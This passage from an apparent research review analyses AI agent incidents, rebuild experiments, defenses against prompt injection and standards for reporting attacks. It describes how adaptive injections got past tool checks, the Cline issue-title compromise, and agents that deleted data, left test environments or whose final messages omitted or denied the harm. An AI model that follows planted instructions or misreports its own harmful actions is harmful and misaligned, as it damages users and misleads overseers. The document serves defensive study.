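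These high rates don't all measure the models' judgment. In two of the supported rebuilds, the malicious mail server copied every message, so any agent that sent mail counted as harmful. An agent could have avoided this only by inspecting the server or refusing the task.

### Which defenses held

About half of the rebuilds also ran with defenses, which the builders took from the original reports or the vendors' fixes. For some of these, Wang and colleagues also wrote an adaptive variant of the hazard. Adding up the results for the five models gives:

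| Defense | Harmful runs | Harmful runs with an adaptive variant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tools, such as lists of allowed actions | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

Checks on tools often failed because they looked for a particular form of an action. One scanned outgoing messages for account balances, and the adaptive variant got around it by asking for the balances in an attachment. In another rebuild, a tool's description changed after the user had approved it. Harm followed in 15 of 16 runs when the approval depended on the tool's name, but in none of 16 when it depended on a fingerprint of the description, which changed along with the text.

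Tracking the source of data, as CaMeL does, held up best against variants designed to beat it. Confirmation also had a perfect record, but it was tested with an ideal user who approved only what the task required and never got tired of being asked. GPT-5.6-luna finished only 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 without a defense, while the other four models finished a larger share with confirmation than without a defense. These rates are hard to compare because the two groups contained different tasks.

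Some caution is also warranted in interpreting the zeros. At least five of the 62 rebuilds tested with defenses had caused no harm in the main runs, even without defenses, so there was no harm for the defenses to prevent.

Warnings can help if they are specific. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues used the rebuilds on which each model failed most often, with harm in 85% to 98% of runs. They added a note to every tool result, naming the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would drop the live database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then caused harm in 1 of 40 runs. The other models improved less, and caused harm in up to 62% of runs. A neutral note of the same length had little effect, so the extra text alone didn't explain the improvement.

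Repeating the user's rule helped much less, leaving harm at 67% to 80%. This may help explain why Lemkin's repeated warnings didn't protect him. An agent that doesn't realize a test will delete live data won't connect the test with an order to leave the data alone. But someone can warn the agent about the shared database only if they already know it's shared, and then they could separate the databases instead.

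### Reading a failed rerun

The sociologist Harry Collins coined the term "experimenter's regress" for a problem he found in the search for gravitational waves. From 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting them with large aluminum bars. Other groups built detectors and mostly found nothing. Critics concluded that Weber was wrong, but he could reply that their detectors weren't good enough. Physicists had to see whether a detector picked up the waves to know whether it worked, but they needed a working detector to know whether there were any waves.

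A rerun of an agent incident may fail to reproduce the harm because the reported cause wasn't the real one, because models have improved since, or because the rebuild lacks something that mattered in the original. Running the same rebuild more times with the same model would not tell us which explanation is right.

Physicists can partly escape the regress by calibrating a detector, which means feeding it a known pulse to see whether it responds. ROGUE-AI's equivalent is to test rebuilds with a cheap model told to follow every instruction it reads. If even this model can't cause the harm, the rebuild may be faulty. The check flagged 44 of the 51 rebuilds that failed in the main runs, but only 6 of the 55 supported or suggestive ones. Most of the failures therefore appear to be better evidence about the rebuilds than about how cautious current models are.

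However, the calibration was often wrong. Older or weaker models caused the harm in 23 of those 51 rebuilds without any changes. Only seven of the 51 had not been flagged, so at least 16 of the 23 had been. The harm was possible in those rebuilds, but the reckless model hadn't caused it in its two or three runs. Collins had a related doubt about calibration in physics, which assumes that the artificial pulse resembles the real signal. Similarly, a model told to be reckless doesn't necessarily make the same mistakes as one trying to be helpful.

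Older models are therefore the better test of whether models have improved. If an older model causes the harm in an unchanged rebuild but not in the control, the rebuild contains the hazard, and improvement is a likely reason that current models avoid it. The argument is weaker when the model that fails is small rather than old. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model released in 2024, reproduced the $441,000 transfer, but the original agent made that mistake well after that release, in February 2026, so the two may have failed for different reasons.

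Testing a newer model on the same rebuilds gives more direct evidence of improvement. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of incident runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models on the same 63 rebuilds. It avoided harm in five rebuilds that at least four of the earlier models had failed. But the comparison leaves out 30 rebuilds because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies, and 15 more because of a setup error, so we can't tell how the model would have acted in those.

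For most of the 12 rebuilds that never reproduced the harm, the most likely explanation is that the rebuild lacked something present in the original incident. Seven involved destructive commands or cloud systems, and their reports contained little about the conversation before the command. Three came from safety evaluations in which agents had left their test environment, and the rebuilt tasks gave agents no reason to leave.

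EchoLeak and the GitHub attack are harder to explain. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the planted requests as attacks, so at least some of the text evidently reached the model. Models may have become better at identifying such requests, or the rebuilt text may have been cruder than the original. Invariant Labs published screenshots of the whole GitHub attack, so there is little reason to think it never worked.

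ROGUE-AI did not expose any false reports by rerunning incidents. An agent found the two contradicted reports by reading their sources, and Wang and colleagues then left them out of the rebuilds. It would have been useful to include a few false reports on purpose. No agent deleted the Swedish television show, for example, but an agent might well delete a video folder under the right conditions. If the system had "reproduced" that deletion, we would know that a successful rerun is weak evidence that an agent caused the original accident.

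### How much depends on the builder

One part of the study measures how much a result depends on who built the test, using 11 incidents that GPT-5.6-sol rebuilt without seeing the existing versions. Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 11 of 30 incident runs in the new versions and 11 of 33 in the old ones, almost the same rate. But the two versions agreed in only 6 of the 11 cases on whether the incident repeated. The averages may therefore be fairly reliable even though the verdict on any one incident is not. Some of the disagreement is probably chance, since each version had only about three incident runs.

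The small number of runs also limits what the study can show about a single model. A model that causes no harm in three runs could still have a true harm rate of up to 56%, by the formula Wang and colleagues use. They repeated 15 of the rebuilds 30 times or more, but only with GPT-5.6-luna. One rebuild, of an incident in which agents edited a wiki without approval, had caused harm in one of three runs and then did so in 12 of 30 repeats.

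Models also made many of the judgments about which rebuilds were fit to use. When tested, the reviewers and automatic checks rejected all 8 faulty builds, but also 11 of 18 sound ones. Wang and colleagues later found that seven reproduced rebuilds, five of them supported, had no control that differed from the incident version only in the hazard, so some of the harm they attributed to the hazard may have had another cause.

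The environments were simulations too, and all the models worked through the same simple program, which gave them between 10 and 26 turns. To see whether the program mattered, the researchers ran two real coding products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, on ten of the rebuilds, three times each, unattended and with approval prompts off. Both products caused harm in only one rebuild, but in all three runs of it. In that rebuild, the user wanted some documents reorganized, and the files on the computer were empty placeholders for documents stored in Apple's iCloud. The agent copied the placeholders and deleted the originals.

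In the Replit rebuild, both products stopped and asked for permission because of the code freeze. The same two models had caused harm about as often in the researchers' own program as they did in the products, which is reassuring about the simulation. But all ten rebuilds involved destructive actions, so the check did not test how either product handles planted text or a malicious skill.

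## Do demonstrations show which risks matter most?

Wang and colleagues chose the incidents they rebuilt from a catalog of 199. The catalog also lets readers compare the attacks researchers demonstrate with the harm people report. The two barely overlap, since most demonstrations were prompt injection and most reported harm involved no attacker. Demonstrations are therefore a poor guide to what has gone wrong with agents so far. They could still predict what criminals will do next, but that is harder to check.

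### The makeup of the incident catalog

Of the 199 incidents, 72 caused harm in the wild and 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on products people could already use. The rest came from vendors' own evaluations (28) or from threat reports about attack campaigns against agents (10). Wang and colleagues found almost opposite patterns in the two large groups:

| | Researchers' demonstrations | Harm in the wild |
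|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 89 | 72 |
| Involved an attacker | 88 | 10 |
| Were prompt injection | 76 | 2 |

The demonstrated injections mostly exposed private data (44 cases) or changed a system without permission (27). Among the 72 real-world incidents, the most common harm was lost data, which occurred in 32, while only 10 involved disclosed data.

In most of the accidents, the agent was doing roughly what its user had asked. In 23 of the 72 incidents, the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database, folder or recipient. In 21, it took a drastic step that a company would normally require someone to approve, a cause the researchers call unchecked authority. In another accident, an OpenClaw assistant was supposed only to suggest emails for deletion. It lost that instruction when it condensed its record of the conversation, and then deleted more than 200 emails.

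Models assigned these labels, so some are probably wrong. When a model labeled the 72 incidents again without seeing the first labels, its labels matched them on whether there was an attacker in 66 incidents. Even if the original labels were wrong in the other six, at least 56 incidents would have had no attacker. The labels matched on the cause in only 55 incidents, so the gap between 23 and 21 means little.

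### How an event gets into a catalog

The catalog includes only publicly reported events that caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. It would exclude a researcher's month of failed attempts to break an agent, even if the researcher published them. The 76 injections therefore show that such attacks can work on many products, but not how often they fail.

Researchers also have practical reasons to prefer attacks to accidents. They can plan an injection, repeat it and report it to the vendor as a flaw, whereas an accident depends on an agent making a mistake by itself. A new attack also makes a better story than another agent deleting a folder. An editor probably wouldn't have run Constantin's July article if all four teams had failed.

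Accidents often become public because the victim posts about them. Alexey Grigorev wrote a blog post about losing the live database of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data, after Claude Code ran a command that destroyed the site's systems. Nick Davidov posted on X that Anthropic's Cowork agent had deleted his wife's photos. People who already write publicly about software are more likely to post about an accident than a company whose agent has lost its customers' records, so the catalog probably misses many accidents.

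It may miss an even larger share of data thefts. People usually notice when their files disappear, but a theft leaves the files in place. The agent may not mention the theft either, as one in Shaw's tests did not. Researchers therefore most often demonstrate a harm that victims are unlikely to notice, and the true number of injections in the wild could be much higher than two.

### What the Agent Incident Registry adds

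Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, describe a second catalog, published in September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and the press, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates they had 487 records of events disclosed since 2022. They separate the way an event became public from whether it hurt anyone:

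| How the event became public | Records | Caused real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reported a flaw to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| An attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| A failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

More than half of the records are disclosures or demonstrations, and only five of those caused real harm. One of the five was a demonstration in which code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to take part. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, does not count as harmful here because nobody has documented harm to a customer, although the paper about it called it a "real-world" exploit.

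Attackers were behind a larger share of harmful events in the registry than of incidents in Wang and colleagues' catalog. The registry includes 81 events in which a generative AI system itself acted and real harm resulted. Of these, 44, or more than half, were attacks in the wild, and 34 were failures without an attacker. In Wang and colleagues' catalog, attackers were behind 10 of 72 incidents.

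Much of this difference probably comes from the inclusion rules. Wang and colleagues left out cases in which an agent's owner wanted the harm, such as a criminal using an agent to break into companies, while the registry includes misuse. Wang and colleagues also counted campaigns from threat reports separately from harm in the wild. Neither choice is wrong, but anyone who quotes "most harm has no attacker" or "most harm comes from attackers" needs to say which catalog the claim came from.

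The registry is meant, according to its title, to help prevent repeated failures, and some kinds of accident do recur in it, including destructive commands and agents publishing things nobody asked them to. But it can't show how often they recur, because a whole campaign gets one record, however many victims it had. Under that rule, the campaign behind 335 malicious OpenClaw skills would get one record, and so would the deletion of one user's folder.

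Of the 92 failures without an attacker, 44 involved physical machines with automatic control other than generative AI. This count comes from comparing the registry's totals with and without generative AI. Those 44 failures provide little evidence about agents built on language models.

A single prolific researcher can shift the statistics too. Johann Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red, is the largest source, with 75 of the 336 records in which a generative system acted. None of the 75 involved real harm. Leaving them out raises the share of records with real harm from 24% to 31%, even though agents are no less safe. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading such shares as measures of risk. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives the company an interest in how people see these incidents.

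### Prompt injection on live websites

Catalogs depend on someone reporting an event, but researchers can search the web directly for planted instructions. Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, report searching 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers.

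They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and found 31,206 matches. Two reviewers grouped similar matches, inspected unclear cases individually, and confirmed 15,387 as instructions meant for a machine. Common false matches included tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Google had the same problem on a larger scale in a similar scan published in April 2026. Most of its initial matches came from harmless material such as research papers and security articles.

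The confirmed instructions had these aims, and some had more than one:

| Aim | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupting or degrading the AI's work | 8,894 |
| Protecting content or personal information from reuse | 4,093 |
| Finding out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Overriding the AI's task for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

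Many of these instructions look more like attempts by website owners to keep AI crawlers away than attacks by criminals on users. The most common one, with 3,504 copies, was to return random numbers. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had added 81% of the instructions to their own sites. About two-thirds of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an instruction then. Some instructions were nastier, including 157 meant to make the AI run a command, such as one to delete files or a database.

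To test whether the instructions worked, the researchers chose 100 distinct ones and asked 13 models to summarize the pages containing them. They gave each model every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or about 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, when small models read plain text, which removes the clues that an instruction was hidden on the page. The rate for commercial models such as GPT was 0.6%. Some of the apparent resistance occurred because the longer formats exceeded what some models could read. In six runs, a model flagged the injection but still followed it.

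These figures allow a rough estimate of the background risk. The Common Crawl sample had about eight affected pages per million. A model that followed 1.6% of the instructions it encountered would follow about one for every eight million pages it read, and most of those instructions would only spoil a summary.

That is reassuring about random browsing, but attackers can also email an agent or push a page up the search results. The study also tested summaries rather than agents with tools. It searched for known English phrases in pages that Common Crawl could reach, so it would have missed instructions in most social media posts, in images, or on sites that show them only to particular agents. Khodayari and Acharya therefore treat their count as a lower bound.

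### Has prompt injection crowded out ordinary mistakes?

The catalogs show that the risks people demonstrate differ from those that appear in records of harm. Some people conclude from figures like these that prompt injection has received too much attention and ordinary mistakes too little. But the catalogs don't show that work on prompt injection has displaced work on ordinary mistakes, which would take evidence about how people spend their time and money.

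The best evidence that harm caused by agents during ordinary tasks is neglected comes from benchmarks. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a public benchmark with 1,054 cases. Each case plants an attacker's instruction in a tool's response, so an agent could pass them all and still delete its owner's database during routine work. Wang and colleagues cite a review of 40 safety benchmarks, most of which test dangers from outside the agent. They also list at least six recent benchmarks that test for harm during ordinary tasks, so the gap may be closing.

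Accidents have only recently become a large part of the public record. In Wang and colleagues' catalog, 13 of the 63 incidents from 2025 had no attacker, compared with 77 of the 136 from the first ten months of 2026. A security team setting priorities at the end of 2025 could reasonably have thought that attacks were the main problem. Part of the rise may reflect what companies chose to disclose, since about 27 of the 90 incidents without an attacker came from vendors' own evaluations.

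Work on excess permissions and prompt injection also overlaps. The usual remedy for excess permissions is the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs. This limits the damage from both injected instructions and mistakes. "The impact scales with AI privilege," says Mayur Sewani of Forcepoint, a security company that found ten planted instructions on live web pages, in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. He considers a browser assistant that can only summarize low-risk. The lethal trifecta and Meta's Rule of Two are also advice about permissions, and both grew out of worries about injection.

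But the overlap has limits. Meta's rule would have allowed SaaStr's coding agent to change the live database as long as it never read text from strangers. An injection filter wouldn't have helped either, because there was no injected text to find. A team that tests only for injection and then buys a filter has done little about the accidents that dominate Wang and colleagues' catalog. This more modest criticism is well supported, but the claim that injection research has crowded out other work is not.

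### Demonstrations as early warnings

The opposite view is that demonstrations reveal attacks before criminals adopt them, so a low count of real attacks doesn't prove that the risk is low. In April 2026 Google reported that attackers had not yet made large-scale use of methods that researchers published in 2025. Most of what it found on the web was pranks, search engine manipulation and attempts to deter AI crawlers. But it found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025, and expected further growth. Google didn't publish the underlying counts, so it is hard to tell whether this was a large increase or a few extra pages.

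By then, an attacker had used a demonstration by the researcher Adnan Khan. Khan had found that a stranger could take control of the AI system that sorted issues, a kind of public request, for the coding agent Cline by writing a certain issue title. Because that system shared stored files with Cline's release process, the stranger could then steal the credentials for publishing new versions. Khan reported the flaw privately, but Willison writes that Cline's developers failed to deal with the report promptly. On 17 February 2026, someone published an unauthorized version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw on users' computers. That version could have done something more harmful, but it didn't.

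Khan's demonstration was an accurate warning, but it also helped the attacker. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* reports that the attacker copied the planted text from Khan's public repository. Khan had tested the text only on a copy of Cline's project, according to a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database. We can't tell whether someone else would have found the flaw without him.

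The number of victims is uncertain too. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads over eight hours. The headline equates downloads with compromised machines, but Tenable's test showed that download counts on that registry are a poor measure of the number of users.

Security companies have since reported more signs of criminal interest. In March 2026 Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, described the first injection it had seen that was meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. In July, Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two campaigns found by Zscaler. One used fake software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Both pushed their pages up the search results, a kind of targeting that an estimate for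 random browsing leaves out. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

These reports support the early-warning view better than the incident counts do, but they come mostly from companies that sell protection. A planted instruction also shows only that someone tried an attack, not that anyone lost money. Researchers have also been demonstrating injection through web pages and emails since early 2023. If few real losses appear by 2028, people could still say that criminals haven't caught up yet. The prediction would need a date and a number to be falsifiable in Herley's sense.

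A low count of real injections could mean that few attackers are trying, that many try and fail, or that some succeed unnoticed. There is some evidence that many fail, because current models rarely followed the planted text in Wang and colleagues' reruns, and vendors fixed almost all the flaws on Willison's list. If so, the demonstrations may have helped prevent the harm they showed was possible, and the low count would not be a good reason to discount them.

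### Data that would help decide

Vendors are in the best position to separate these explanations. They could publish how many tasks their agents carry out, with what permissions, and how many end in harm from each cause. They could also report how many planted instructions their agents encounter and how many they follow. Public reports can't fill this gap, partly because the sources for 390 of the registry's 487 records don't show whether any safeguard worked.

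Asking people to report incidents voluntarily would help less. NASA has long collected such reports from aviation, and Kumar and colleagues note that NASA itself says the reports can't be used to determine how often a problem occurs. A better method would be for an independent group to examine a random sample of agents' logs, including those for tasks that nobody had complained about. To look for unnoticed theft, companies could place decoy passwords among the data their agents can read. If someone later tried to use one, the company would know that its data had leaked and could check the logs to see whether the agent was responsible.

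If agents encountered many planted instructions, followed almost none and leaked few decoys, developers would have good reason to shift effort toward ordinary mistakes. If agents encountered few but followed a large share, the low count would mostly reflect a lack of attackers, and developers would have good reason to treat the demonstrations as warnings. The size of the losses also matters, since one emptied bank account may do more harm than hundreds of deleted drafts.

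Logs wouldn't show whether attention to injection has crowded out other work. To find out, someone could ask companies what they have spent on injection defenses and whether their agents can still write to a live database.

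## What is the least a report should disclose?

Outsiders can only ask vendors for the logs that would show which risks matter most, but people who publish informal experiments already have most of the information their readers need. They know which model they ran, how many times they tried and what they sell, but they often don't write it down. Disclosing nine items, most of them a line long, would have prevented many of the misunderstandings in the cases so far.

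### Details that a rerun needs

The best evidence about missing details comes from ROGUE-AI's failed rebuilds. Current models caused no harm in 51 rebuilds. Wang and colleagues found that 11 of these needed a product detail that the original report had left out, and restoring it was enough to make the attack work in eight of them. In four attacks, the missing detail was automatic image display, which someone who uses the product every day might not think to mention.

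Wang and colleagues also list what incident reports seldom include: the model and its version, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the software around the model, the earlier conversation, and the tool output just before the harmful action. Because so few reports name the model, they tested current models instead of the original ones. They could therefore show that an accident can happen with current models, but usually not whether the original agent would have repeated it.

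Formal research has similar gaps. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of attacks on agents, all of which had released code, attack prompts, data or scripts. Incomplete records of what the agent was doing during a run made the results harder to reproduce, and the studies measured success in different ways. Baek and colleagues caution that released code may be incomplete or not run. A report therefore needs to describe the test even if it links to a repository.

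### The agent's own account

Accident reports often rely on the agent's explanation of what it did, which is unreliable. In ROGUE-AI, the final message omitted or denied the harm in 18 of GPT-5.6-luna's 49 harmful runs and in more than half of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. Replit's agent also wrongly told Lemkin that his data could not be recovered.

What an agent writes before it acts can also leave out hazards. Wang and colleagues had a model examine 164 harmful runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, the agent had already read something that revealed the hazard, such as a list of zero-byte files, but never named the hazard before acting. In 15 of those runs, it quoted the evidence without treating it as a risk. These counts are approximate because a model made the judgments. Still, a reader would have learned more from a log of what the tools returned than from the agent's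 commentary.

A report's author can quote the agent's explanation, but should label it as the agent's output and check for the harm elsewhere, such as in the database or the stranger's mailbox.

### A minimum list

The following minimum combines lessons from these failures and the earlier cases, and no standards body has adopted it. An item is essential if a reader could badly misjudge the result without it and the author can supply it without running more experiments.

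| Item | What to write | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Essential** | | |
| Model and date | Exact model name and version, how the author reached it, and the dates of the test | Anthropic upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet without changing its name |
| Agent software and settings | Name and version, system prompt, the user's request, and any product feature the attack needs | Eight rebuilt incidents produced harm only after the builder restored a product detail |
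| Permissions | What the agent could read, change and send, and which actions needed approval | LayerX left out the approval setting that Anthropic said the attack required |
| Threat model | What the attacker can send, see and know, and what access they already need | SquareX and Perplexity agreed on most of the facts but not on the danger |
| Success test | The exact event that counted, and who or what checked for it | Shaw rescored the same runs, and the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2% |
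| Attempts and successes | Both numbers, plus the tries spent developing the attack | A screenshot of one success fits an attack that nearly always works and one that almost never does |
| Details withheld | What the author left out, why and until when, and when the vendor heard about the problem | Readers can't otherwise tell a deliberate gap from an oversight |
| Author's interests | Employer, sponsor, prize money and related products | SquareX, LayerX and OX Security sold protection against problems like those they reported |
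| **Essential for some claims** | | |
| Control run | The result without the suspected cause or the defense, or a statement that there was no control | Irarrázaval couldn't tell whether his prompt or the model had protected Fiu |
| **Desirable** | | |
| Full log | Every tool call with its inputs and results, and the earlier conversation | The agent's own account may omit the harm |
| Ordinary tasks | How many harmless tasks the agent finished under the same settings | An assistant can keep a secret by ignoring all its mail |
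| Kinds of attack | Which kinds the author tried, and which they didn't | A defense may stop one kind and miss another |

A control run takes about as much work as the test itself, so requiring one from everybody would be unreasonable. Practitioners need one if they blame a particular cause or credit a particular defense, but not if they claim only that an attack is possible. In six of ROGUE-AI's rebuilds, agents also caused harm in the control, mostly in two shopping tasks. Without the controls, Wang and colleagues would have blamed the hazard for harm that had another cause.

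A report should say how many tries went into developing an attack and, separately, how many times the finished version was tried. The first number shows how much work an attacker has to do, and repeated tries of the finished version show how reliable it is. Without the first number, a tester could rewrite an attack 40 times and then report that it worked on the first try, which would be true of the final version but would hide the work behind it.

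The essential items don't take up much space. For the email assistant that ended its summary with a limerick, an imaginary author might write:

> I tested this on 3 and 4 March 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, through Anthropic's API and my own script. The system prompt is below. The assistant could read one test inbox and could not send mail. The attacker can send one email and never sees the summary. I counted a try as a success if the summary ended with a limerick, and I read every summary myself. After 12 drafts, the final email worked in 14 of 20 tries. Without the planted line, the same email produced no limericks in 20 tries. I told Anthropic on 5 March and am withholding the wording until 1 June. I don't sell security products.

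This covers all nine items in under 120 words. A reader could still doubt any of it, but would know exactly what to check.

### What existing proposals add

Three groups have proposed longer lists of what to report, and a fourth has proposed a way to describe the attack itself. Each proposal has parts worth using, though most of the detail is meant for companies, databases or researchers.

Pustozerova and colleagues consulted 23 experts about attacks on agents and arrived at 17 elements that a report should disclose. Their most useful idea is to separate what the design allowed from what happened. They ask which tools the agent could use and which it did use, and how much autonomy it had in theory and in practice. For example, if an agent writes code that exposes private data, it matters whether a person approved the code before it went live, and a blogger can state that in one sentence.

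Most of their other elements are too burdensome for a blog post. They include all the text the model produced while reasoning, everything the agent read or wrote, and every message between agents. A company with automatic logging could collect these, but a hobbyist often can't get them from a commercial product. The list also includes authentication tokens, which nobody should publish while they still work. Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which elements should be mandatory, and they worry that too much administration could itself cause failures.

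*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) proposes 15 fields for a public database of AI flaws, modeled on the databases for ordinary software. The fields include an identification number, a list of affected products, advice on fixes and a current status, such as "patched". A status line would be especially useful in blog posts, because people keep finding and sharing them long after the vendor has fixed the flaw.

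Two of the fields, root cause and severity score, require more information than an outsider usually has. Fazelnia and colleagues argue that the standard severity scale fits AI systems badly, but their worked example gives a score of 9.0 out of 10 to an attack that reveals whether a person's record was in a model's training data. The example also names Facebook as the creator of a model called "Google Prediction API & Amazon ML". People who have to fill in many fields will enter something even when they don't know the answer, which can make a report look more reliable than it is.

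*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing forms for reporting AI flaws, which had between 7 and 53 fields, and introduced a new one. The new form has up to 30 fields, six of them compulsory. Following a 2025 paper on reporting AI flaws, it accepts accidents and hazards as well as security holes, so both Lemkin and Invariant Labs could have used it.

AI developers told Longpre and colleagues that a model's name is not enough to fix a problem. People can use different versions and modes of Claude, and they can reach it on Anthropic's website, through its API or inside another company's product, such as the code editor Cursor. Developers need to know which of these the reporter used, but most forms only have a field for the model. The minimum list therefore includes how the author reached the model. The form's categories of harm, legal jurisdictions and machine-readable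 format help the people who process reports, but would add little to a post.

The fourth proposal came out in November 2026. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, argue that prompt injection is a family of attacks, and describe it along nine dimensions with two possible answers each:

| Question | Possible answers | Why it matters for defense |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system trust the source? | No, or yes | Limits on untrusted text don't apply to a poisoned file that the system trusts |
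| Does the attack arrive in one piece? | One, or several | A filter that checks pages separately may miss instructions split between them |
| Can the user see the planted text? | Visible, or hidden | A person can't reject text that the screen doesn't display |
| Could a person understand it once it was visible? | Directly, or only after decoding or translation | The model may understand an encoding that the filter doesn't |
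| Does it wait for a condition? | No, or yes | A test that never meets the condition will miss the attack |
| Does it try to change the agent's memory or settings? | No, or yes | The effect can outlast the original text |
| Does it concern the same topic as the user's task? | No, or yes | Text on the same topic is harder to tell from legitimate content |
| What does it try to change? | The agent's actions, or only their content | A payment can go to the wrong account through the expected tool |
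| Is the user's task meant to succeed anyway? | No, or yes | A correct answer can hide an extra, unauthorized step |

Whether an agent's action counts as a successful attack can depend on the user's request as well as the planted text. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a document tells its reader to send the finished report to a certain address. If the user asked for a summary, the agent should only describe that instruction, but if the user asked it to do what the document says, sending the report is part of the job. A report that reproduces the planted text but omits the user's request may not give readers enough information to tell whether it describes an attack.

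The labels also show how little some defense claims cover. Chang and colleagues classified the attacks in nine benchmarks. Most were a single visible instruction in plain language that takes effect immediately and does not change the agent's memory. One collection contains 208,095 different attacks from a public competition, but they cover only four scenarios. A defense could stop nearly all of these attacks and still fail against an instruction that stays in the agent's memory and takes effect only when the user mentions an invoice.

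Labeling every attack in all nine ways would be too much for most blog posts, and it would require the author to know the system's trust rules and what it remembers. The author could just state the type that most of the attacks share and mention any exceptions. For example, someone who has tested a defense could write, "I tried only visible, plain-English instructions, and none that targeted memory."

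None of the four proposals lists a control run, and only FLARE-AI includes a success rate, which is optional. This is probably because they grew out of records of software flaws and accidents. An ordinary software exploit either works on a given version or doesn't, and an accident has usually happened once, so there was little reason to ask for a rate. Chang and colleagues do recommend recording what the agent did separately from what the attacker intended, because the same attack can have different outcomes in different runs.

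### A card for the HackMyClaw challenge

Irarrázaval's contest is a good test of the minimum list because he disclosed more than most people do. The table uses only his first report on the contest, *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, which links to an attack log and the agent's configuration.

| Item | Given in the February post | Blank in the February post |
|---|---|---|
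| Model and date | Claude Opus 4.6, over three days | Exact dates and model settings |
| Agent software and settings | OpenClaw, with the 15-line security prompt in full | OpenClaw's version, and how often Fiu checked its mail |
| Permissions | The prompt's rules against running commands, changing its own files and sending data out | Which of these actions the software would have allowed, and the rule that Fiu needed approval to send mail |
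| Threat model | Anyone could email Fiu to try to get the contents of secrets.env | What contestants knew in advance and what they could see afterwards |
| Success test | Fiu reveals the contents of the file | Whether a partial or disguised leak counted, and how Irarrázaval checked |
| Attempts and successes | 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders, with no successes | How many emails Fiu skipped, and how many came before and after each restart |
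| Details withheld | Nothing stated | Whether he held anything back |
| Author's interests | Corgea sponsored the prize, with "no strings attached" | What Corgea does, and whether he had any other interest in the result |
| Control run | None, though he would have liked to test weaker models | Results for the same emails without the security prompt |
| Ordinary tasks | One harmless email that Fiu treated with suspicion | How many harmless emails it handled properly |

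Every essential item except the details withheld has at least a partial answer. Irarrázaval also volunteered some facts that weakened his own result: Fiu skipped emails, he had to restart it, and Fiu inferred that it was part of an exercise. A form with fixed boxes might not have prompted him to mention any of these.

The most important missing detail is how many emails Fiu skipped. If Fiu skipped half of them, the test of how the model handles attacks it has read was half as large as it appears. The missing control is the next most important gap.

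Some of the other missing details were published elsewhere. For example, Irarrázaval explained the approval rule and the mail schedule on Hacker News. But a reader who saw only the post could easily think Fiu had been answering its attackers, because he mentions that most replies were "one-liners". Two more sentences in the post would have prevented this misunderstanding.

### Do bounty programs ask for a success rate?

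At least one large vendor already requires a minimum success rate for reported attacks. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would pay for reports of safety problems, including attacks in which planted text makes an agent do something harmful or leak a user's data. To qualify, such an attack must work at least half the time. Someone who wants the money therefore has to repeat the attack and count the results, which many published demonstrations don't do.

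The announcement doesn't give a number of attempts, though, and with only a few it is easy to misjudge whether an attack meets the threshold. Suppose a researcher tries an attack ten times and reports it if it works at least five times. An attack with a true success rate of 40% would pass about 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would fail about 17% of the time. Reporting "7 of 10" or "70 of 100" is more useful than stating that the attack met the threshold.

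A vendor has good reasons for such a rule, since its staff can't thoroughly investigate every report of an attack that worked once. But the threshold only determines which reports OpenAI will pay for. An attack that works 10% of the time falls below it but is still dangerous if the attacker can send many emails. Researchers who find such an attack may improve it until it qualifies, or publish it on a blog instead. If many do, the attacks reported to OpenAI will be more reliable than those its users face.

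Other companies may set a different threshold or none. Kotheimer and Di Bartolo write in *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)* that Google's program also pays for reports of data theft and unauthorized actions caused by planted text. Longpre and colleagues note that Google defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in that program.

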